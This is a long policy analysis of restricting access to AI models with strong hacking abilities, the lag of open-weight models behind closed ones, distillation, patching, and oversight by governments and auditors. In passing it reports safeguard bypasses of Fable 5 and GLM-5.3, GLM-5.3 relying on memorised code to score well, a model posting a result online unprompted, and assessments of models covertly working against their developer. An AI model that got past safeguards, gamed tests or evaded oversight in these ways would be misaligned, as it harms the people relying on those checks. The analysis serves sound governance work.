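If a provider refuses to write an exploit, an attacker can ask another model, so restricting access helps only while attackers have nothing comparable. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it expected other developers' models to gain the ability to build exploits, and it wanted to give trusted defenders a head start.

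Suppose the maintainer of the file-transfer program gets a restricted model in April and attackers get an equally good one in September. If the maintainer repairs a flaw in June and users install the repair by August, attackers can't use the flaw when they get their model. If the maintainer finds it in June but repairs it in November, attackers have two months to use it. The argument for delaying attackers' access therefore depends on the ability to find flaws staying scarce for a while and on defenders finishing their repairs in that time.

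### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are the simplest way for attackers to avoid a provider's controls. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares them with closed models using an Epoch AI index that combines several cybersecurity benchmarks into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the top open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. This put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), a lag of six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

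However, Z.ai had released the weights in late August. Based on the same scores, the lag to that release was about four to six months. The lag measured to October shows how old the freely available ability was by then, but the lag measured to August is closer to the time defenders had before attackers could download it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by comparing their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on short tasks that each test one skill, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched a closed model released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer network tests. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured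 lags of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) gives a shorter lag of about three months. Raschka used benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis to compare Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on December 3, with the best publicly available closed models. Raschka's figure covers overall ability, while Epoch AI's October figure covers only cybersecurity. Raschka's is also seven weeks newer and concerns a different open-weight model.

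Open-weight models may be further behind closed models in hacking than in other work. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026, shorter than its later figure for cybersecurity. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the opposite for GLM-5.2. It judged the model's overall ability similar to that of a closed model from December 2025 and its hacking ability similar to that of one from February 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-month lag overall therefore isn't enough to work out how far behind it is at hacking.

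| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best at each date since January | General ability | 4 on average |
| AISI, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability; cybersecurity | About 6; about 4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | About 3 |

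A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The leading US models, with their safeguards off, averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models gained the most serious kind of control, the ability to run any code, in 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. An attacker with only open-weight models that month therefore could not exploit such flaws as well as one with access to the leading US models.

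Such scores are harder to interpret when the model has already seen the code. The testing firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). A model that remembers the original code can spot the planted change, but this doesn't help it find flaws in a company's private code. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the finding makes the size of the gap between open and closed models less certain but doesn't show whether it is larger or smaller.

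### Anthropic's forecast

On June 2, 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. By June 23, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was outperforming Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). OpenAI also restricted access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, so the model did little to help attackers.

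GLM-5.3 mattered more because anyone could download it. Z.ai published the model's weights less than three months after the forecast and just under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai used the MIT licence, which lets people alter the model and pass it on.

Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic in September, concluded that models similar to Mythos Preview had "now arrived". Other evidence is less clear. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. When Irregular tested it on carrying out 13 multi-stage attacks, it completed three at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. Among closed models, Irregular had first seen similar progress from GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

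If GLM-5.3 counts as Mythos-class, a dangerous open-weight model appeared sooner than the forecast predicted. By a stricter standard, it is too early to judge the prediction, because its six-to-twelve-month window began only this week. A few companies had strong hacking models by autumn, but arguably too few to call "many".

Anthropic was right to worry about safeguards. Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Irregular's test also supports this concern, since the released model refused none of the 13 attacks.

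### Copying a model's abilities

A developer can catch up by training its own model from scratch, but copying a stronger model through distillation may be quicker. The copier sends many questions to the stronger model, called the teacher, saves the answers, and trains another model, the student, to give similar ones. The US think tank CNAS (2026) explains that developers often use distillation legitimately, for example to make a smaller and cheaper version of their own model.

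A student model trained on a teacher model's answers can learn the teacher's skills without its safeguards. This training doesn't reproduce the provider's separate filters. The student learns the teacher's refusals only if the copier leaves them in the training data, and a copier who wants a compliant model can delete them.

Blocking dangerous answers doesn't fully prevent distillation from passing on dangerous skills. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student model trained on harmless coding and defensive security work may learn skills that are also useful for attacks. Blocks may still leave the student weaker at the tasks they cover. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did much worse than US models at exploits. That would make sense if its developer had trained it on answers from models whose filters withheld working exploits, but the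 test scores alone can't establish this.

Providers also try to detect the copying. In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions. Anthropic judged these to be attempts at distillation. Vetting makes it harder to open thousands of accounts for the most restricted models, but copiers can still use the public versions.

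In November 2026, OpenAI described a study of how cyber ability passes from a teacher model to a student model. Every training run started from the same student. For the baseline, the student was trained on the teacher's answers, reasoning summaries and tool use, which users can normally see. OpenAI then tested how much more cyber ability the student gained from the teacher's exact reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy because it can contain steps that the final answer leaves out.

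OpenAI therefore hides the exact reasoning, and attackers try to recover it. In an internal test, automated attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time against the updated ones on GPT-6.2 Astra. If these rates held over 16 million attempts, a copier would recover about 32,000 pieces of reasoning instead of 8.6 million. However, the test measured only the recovery of hidden reasoning, and a copier can still train on the visible answers.

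Theft of the weights would be worse than imitation, because the thief would have the model itself, without any lag. Unreleased models would be exposed too. A government that stole a model would also have good reason to keep the theft secret, so defenders might believe they still had a head start.

### From a discovered flaw to a protected user

Defenders used the first months to look for flaws. By early June, Anthropic's Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. By July, the count of verified flaws had reached at least 129,000, based on a survey of only some of the roughly 200 organisations in the programme. That is about 645 for each organisation in the programme.

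Neither number is a count of repairs. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in Firefox, which shows that a well-staffed organisation can fix many quickly, but we can't infer the other partners' repair records from Mozilla's. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws the models found. It planned to shift its support gradually towards that work.

AI models find software flaws faster than people fix them because a company can speed up the search by running more copies of the model, while each repair needs particular people. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, check that nobody has already reported it, and change the code without breaking anything that depends on it. The project then has to release the new version, and every user has to install it.

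Suppose the maintainer of the file-transfer program receives 60 genuine reports, each taking three hours to check, fix and test. A volunteer who can spare ten hours a week will need 18 weeks to finish those 180 hours of work, which is most of the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3. Many Glasswing partners also use the model to write patches, which should shorten the work, but someone still has to decide whether to trust each patch.

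Attackers can also work backwards from a fix to the flaw it repairs, and in many open projects the changed code is public before users receive the update. Epoch AI tested this "patch gap" by giving GLM-5.3 Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered. Working alone in an offline sandbox, the model built attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An attacker could have used them to steal files from the computer of anyone who opened the attacker's web page in one of those versions. The researchers couldn't do the same with Chrome.

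The experiment shows that even a fast-moving project can be exposed to attack after it has written a security fix, if the fix is public before the update is ready. Developers can avoid this fairly easily by keeping security changes private until then, although this is awkward for projects that do all their work in public.

Attackers also move quickly once they know about a flaw. On October 20, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind a large majority of websites, announced an emergency update for two flaws that researchers using AI had worked out how to exploit. A team led by OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative developed the fixes, which came out the next day. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*, the internet company Cloudflare then detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. Many websites, including government ones, went offline as a precaution.

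That month Microsoft also issued its largest software update ever, fixing more than 1,400 flaws, many of which researchers had apparently found with Claude. Google's threat researchers reported that the monthly number of publicly disclosed flaws had doubled during the year. A hospital's IT department has to test updates before installing them, because a bad one can disable equipment, and it probably hasn't added enough staff to keep up with the increase.

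Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he no longer expects defenders to patch every bug, and that they will have to change how they defend systems. Some of that work doesn't depend on finding each flaw. A company can disconnect machines that don't need the internet, install updates automatically and limit what an intruder can reach with one stolen password. Organisations without access to a restricted model can also do this, if they take the warning seriously enough to start.

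### The case against restriction

Critics of restriction argue that it keeps the best tools from most of the people who need them. For months, only about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, a tiny share of those that Anthropic expected to need such tools. Large companies can hire experts to make up for a missing tool, but a volunteer who maintains a small program used by thousands of companies usually can't. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued on these grounds that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams.

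Attackers don't have to apply for access or accept monitoring if they use a model they can run privately. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals gain most from this kind of model because it can help them at every stage of a crime. Such models can also be cheap to use. AISI estimated that a long attempt at breaking into a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the older closed models they roughly matched. If criminals will use these models anyway, a rule that mainly slows defenders helps the criminals.

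In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, amounted to an admission that nobody could keep offensive AI from malicious users any longer.

That argument was premature in June. The best open-weight model was then GLM-5.2, which did not achieve full control in any of the 41 Chrome tests, so restriction still kept a much stronger tool from most attackers. The argument became stronger after August, when GLM-5.3 gave attackers much of what Mythos Preview could do. Withholding Mythos Preview from an honest maintainer now benefits the public very little.

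The newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch AI's cyber index in October, 11 points above GLM-5.3. Restricting their most dangerous uses, or restricting a specialised model such as GPT-6 Cyber, can still help for a while. A provider therefore has a reason to restrict each new ability when it first appears and loosen the rules as open-weight models catch up. Anthropic opened its Mythos models to many more defenders on October 6, a week after publishing its analysis of GLM-5.3, but it vetted them rather than removing the blocks for everyone.

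Defenders could also find many of the same flaws by other means. Axios reported in June that researchers were already doing so without models like Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle said its own system beat Mythos in several tests. If so, people outside the programme lost less than critics claim, but the restriction also kept less from attackers, since skilled criminals could use those other means too.

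### What data would decide between the two?

Repair dates would be the most useful evidence. For each serious flaw a Glasswing partner found, Anthropic could ask when the partner verified it, when a repair was ready and when most users had installed it. If 80% of the repairs had reached most users by late August, the head start would have removed most of the known danger before GLM-5.3 arrived. If only 10% had, the programme would mainly have produced a long and sensitive list of unrepaired flaws.

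Even a high repair rate wouldn't be enough if attackers find different flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, defenders repair 200 of them and an attacker later finds 20. If both sides find flaws at random, about four of the attacker's 20 will already be repaired, and the other 16 will still work. If similar models tend to find the same flaws, the defenders may have repaired nearly all 20. Investigators could measure this overlap by checking how many of the flaws used in real attacks since August had already been reported by a Glasswing partner.

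Which models attackers use would also matter. In October, Reuters reported that a criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies. A provider's restrictions couldn't have directly prevented the break-ins if the agents ran on an open-weight model, but better controls might have if they ran on a closed model through stolen accounts. Victims usually can't tell which kind of model was used, but police who seize an attacker's machines may find either the model's weights or login details for a provider.

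To measure the harm from restricting access, researchers could compare software whose maintainers had early access with similar software whose maintainers applied and had to wait. They would need to account for how attractive each target was to attackers, because Anthropic chose partners whose software was especially important. A change in the rate of successful attacks after August would be more informative than the rate itself.

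The number of attacks across the whole economy isn't enough alone to determine how long restricting access helps. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, points to Epoch AI's work on whether AI's growing cyber ability is affecting people's lives. A steady number of incidents could mean that defenders used their head start well, or that criminals were slow to adopt the new models. A rise could come from open-weight models, or from the many published patches that attackers can study to find vulnerabilities.

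## Who decides on access, and who checks the provider?

Restricted access to AI models leaves two gaps in accountability. A private company decides which hospitals, banks and security firms may use a tool that affects millions of people who have no say in the decision. The same company judges whether its own vetting, blocks and monitoring are effective, and it holds most of the evidence on how well restricted access works. Even if a government chose every customer, it would still need the company's logs to learn what those customers did.

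### June 2026

The US government became directly involved in these decisions on June 2, when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to select those partners. This part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing of model releases.

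On June 9, before the framework existed, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Three days later, it received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from both models. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, even those already in the country. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known US use of export control powers of this kind.

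The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later tested older and weaker models on the same material. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Anthropic's own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

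Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, also found no risk that other public models didn't already present. If he is right, the directive took a product away from hundreds of millions of people without depriving attackers of much.

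On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers, whom it did not name. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI only sent officials a list. Sam Altman was clearer in a staff memo quoted in Park's *The Federal Gate*, writing that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) also reports that the government approved each customer.

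Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government had cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with stricter safeguards, stayed offline. Clearing Mythos 5 first makes some sense if officials cared mainly about who the users were, because it had a short list of known customers and Fable 5 was open to anyone. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

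The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding work more often. The Commerce Department's letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for foreigners abroad and inside the United States. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government before restoring its other partners' access to Mythos 5.

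### The unpublished framework and the list of trusted partners

In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the White House was deciding which companies could use new models. A White House official denied that the White House approved releases. According to the Greek outlet Reporter, the official told CNBC that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company may well agree to a voluntary request after a rival has just lost two products overnight.

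The administration finished the framework by its August deadline and briefed large developers on it, but did not publish it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it released, and that the briefing had largely left out open-source developers.

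There was similar uncertainty about the trusted partners, the organisations that get new models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership in September as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America. Banks had never seen the selection criteria, so they could not prepare applications to meet them. Those left off the list could not tell whether officials had rejected or overlooked them.

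On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord deals more with how companies check themselves than with how they choose customers. On December 3, officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to set deadlines. The companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

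The companies again decide who gets access for most customers. Anthropic and OpenAI run their own access tiers, and the US government takes part in Anthropic's decisions on the highest one. The June order still gives officials a basis for helping to choose who gets early access to the next covered model.

### Who should choose?

The case for letting companies decide who gets access is mostly practical. A developer knows what its model can do and which safeguards are weak, can change a customer's access in minutes, and has the staff to review applications every day. The June directive suggests what can go wrong when officials act quickly on a technical report. Anthropic and OpenAI also have reason to be careful, because a disaster involving an approved customer would damage their business.

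Critics answer that choosing customers gives these companies power over which cybersecurity firms succeed. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Restricting access also lets the developers sell a dangerous capability while appearing responsible, as both consider public share offerings. Anthropic has a further conflict of interest because it sells its own code-scanning product, Claude Security, and decides whether competing vendors may build on the same model. A rejected vendor has little way to confirm that Anthropic treated it fairly.

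Government approval would let people who answer to voters decide who gets access. Intelligence agencies may also know that an applicant is a front for a foreign service even when its paperwork looks perfect. Government agencies can compare several developers' models and make sure that a regional power company gets help even if it is a small customer. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts.

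In June there was no such process. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that political appointees were deciding on access company by company, without a law or oversight. Favouritism is a real danger because officials have their own disputes with companies. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic had sued. When officials don't publish their reasons, outsiders can't tell whether such a dispute influenced a decision.

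Published criteria with a right of appeal would limit both kinds of discretion. If Anthropic refuses the small testing firm that applied for Red Team Access, the firm can reapply, but only to Anthropic. With an appeal, Anthropic would have to identify the criterion the firm failed, and an independent reviewer could look at the evidence and overturn the decision. Competitors would face the same test, and new firms would know what to prepare. The main drawback is that front companies would also know what to prepare. Some evidence would also have to stay secret, although a reviewer with a security clearance could examine it without showing it to the applicant. Appeals take time, so a provider would still need the power to suspend an account immediately and defend the decision afterwards.

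Supporters of broad access would avoid most of these choices. Defenders who need the tools vastly outnumber the organisations that any committee can vet, and whoever decides who gets access gains power over the rest. In *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, Combs (2026) reports that John Coleman of the free-speech group FIRE warned that a few could control a powerful technology without democratic accountability. OpenAI also said that its own preview should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. The case for broad access is strongest when attackers can already get the same abilities from another model, as seems to have been true of the flaws in the Amazon report. It is much weaker when no public model has those abilities.

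Published criteria seem the best basis for deciding routine applications, with the government supplying information about applicants that only it has. They would also make broad access easier to phase in, because a provider could state in advance which blocks it will remove once open-weight models reach a given score.

### Users outside the United States

Nationality is a poor guide to who needs a security tool. The maintainer of the file-transfer program might live in Brazil while most of the servers running it are in Texas. Denying the maintainer access would leave those American servers exposed for longer. After the June directive, Anthropic's foreign Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 but could keep using the company's other models.

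The US government has an argument for getting access first. If an American model can find flaws in American power stations, officials want those flaws repaired before anyone else, including an ally, can look for them. A State Department representative told The National that protecting critical technology was compatible with building alliances around it. But a hospital in Lyon that runs the same software as one in Boston has to wait longer for help, and the French government has no vote in the US decision.

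The policy also affected testing. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that in September the White House asked both companies not to share their newest models with the UK's AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but it did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to US organisations. Losing such access would weaken outside checks everywhere, because the institute has found serious weaknesses, including the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, in safeguards that the developers had tested themselves.

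### What an auditor of customer use would need

An auditor testing a provider's oversight of its customers would start by asking the provider for a list of every flag from the past year. The auditor would draw a random sample from the flags that reviewers upheld and those they dismissed, then reread the flagged conversations without knowing the first decision. The auditor could then estimate how often reviewers punished honest users and how often they cleared guilty ones.

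The auditor would also need to see unflagged activity, because flags don't cover misuse that the software missed. A random sample of it would rarely contain any misuse, but sampling accounts that scored just below the threshold for a flag could work better. Suppose 40 of the 50 malicious accounts that the detector missed in the earlier example were among 20,000 such accounts. A random sample of 1,000 of these would contain two malicious accounts on average, so the auditor would probably find something. This method would still not catch misuse that the software scored as entirely ordinary.

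An auditor could test the provider's monitoring by planting cases of misuse. The auditor would open accounts, use them to attack its own systems, and spread the steps over days or weeks, as a criminal might. A few executives would know about the test, but the monitoring staff would not. If the provider caught 48 of 60 planted operations, its detection rate on such cases would be 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 88%. The result would apply only to the methods tested, so outside specialists who have not seen the detection rules should design the cases. The auditor could also test vetting by submitting an application from an invented testing firm.

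The auditor would use enforcement records to check what the provider did after detecting misuse. For each case, the auditor would want the dates of the first harmful request, the flag, the review and the final action. These dates would show how long the customer kept access after the first harmful request. The records would also show whether the provider treated large customers more leniently, for example by sending one warnings for a month over conduct that got a small customer's account closed the same day.

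The auditor, not the provider, has to choose the samples, and needs the right to publish the results after removing customers' secrets. If customers keep their own logs, the auditor would also need their permission. A dishonest customer would presumably refuse, so the provider would have to make consent a condition of access.

### What outside assessors get now

In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations and included protocols for on-site work, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI says assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. The table combines the assignments ITPro reported with the limits Mother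 Jones described in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for reasons such as security |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
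| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment after training | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Models' behaviour during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience; "deep access" is undefined |

These are useful subjects, but none of the four has an announced task of auditing how customers use the models, for example by sampling their accounts or planting cases of misuse. Apollo's access to flagged behaviours and intervention records comes closest to the evidence described above, but it concerns what models do against their developer's intentions.

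Critics also objected to the limits on the assessors' existing work. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Employees can tell an assessor where to look, which matters most when the assessor doesn't yet know what is missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

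Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but judged that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise. By December 5, Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo, one of the assessors, was also complaining. He wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Six Apollo evaluators were due to spend four months at the company, so there is still time to settle the disagreement, but OpenAI has the stronger position because it controls access.

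Time and staff would limit even an auditor with full access. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An audit of millions of customer accounts would take months, and the auditors would need a way to check any software they used to read the accounts.

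The White House accord could lead to broader audits. It calls for each company to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, which could include its monitoring of customers. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. A company could satisfy it by hiring an auditor to check a narrow part of training, or to run the tests with planted misuse.

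### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework.

That makes the wording of the frameworks important. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and such wording would be hard for a regulator to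 enforce with fines. The scores cover only what companies had written down by 2025, so actual practice may be better or worse.

SB 53 also targets disasters rather than ordinary crime. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a customer used a model to steal one hospital's records, the provider would probably not have to report it under SB 53, even if its monitoring had failed completely.

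New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Those audits may do more than the other reporting duties to close the second gap, if auditors test the monitoring and don't only read policies about it.

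Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include misuse, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Providers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first incident report, depending on the harm. It also calls for independent evaluation of models in many cases, but testing a model before release doesn't show what customers later do with it.

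### Use inside the company

Customer vetting doesn't cover the developer's own staff, who may use stronger models with fewer restrictions months before anyone outside the company. Anthropic's employees used Model 2 heavily while the company had no plans to release it. A dishonest employee could ask such a model for exploits and sell them. The company could also use the model to get ahead of competitors who never get access to it, which would be legal but would concentrate power further.

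The model may also cause harm on its own. When OpenAI's staff used the model that posted its speedrun result online, they saw kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. Limited internal use can therefore be a valuable trial, but only if someone watches the model closely enough to stop it.

The June executive order does little about any of this, because its 30-day period comes before a planned release to trusted partners, and a developer that keeps a model to itself has no such release. The June directive did affect internal use, but only by barring Anthropic's foreign employees, and nationality has little to do with whether an employee is trustworthy. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses behind closed doors. SB 53 partly does this. Frameworks must cover internal deployment, and large developers must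 regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from it, though the companies still write those assessments themselves.

An auditor could examine internal use much as it examines customers' use, by sampling employees' sessions and planting a few improper requests. The company could require two people to approve work with the most dangerous settings, and give the logs to staff outside the research teams. Privacy is less of an obstacle than it is with customers, because the employer already owns the records, but trade secrets are a greater obstacle because the sessions may show how the company builds its next model.

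Courts and regulators can demand evidence that a company would not offer an invited assessor. In November, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. The state still has to prove these allegations, but the lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over internal messages, including the kind that its assessors cannot see.

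The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed them, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), and it reportedly sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. The commission can examine whether a company misled customers about its safeguards, so a company that made few promises would have less to answer for, even if it monitored its users poorly.
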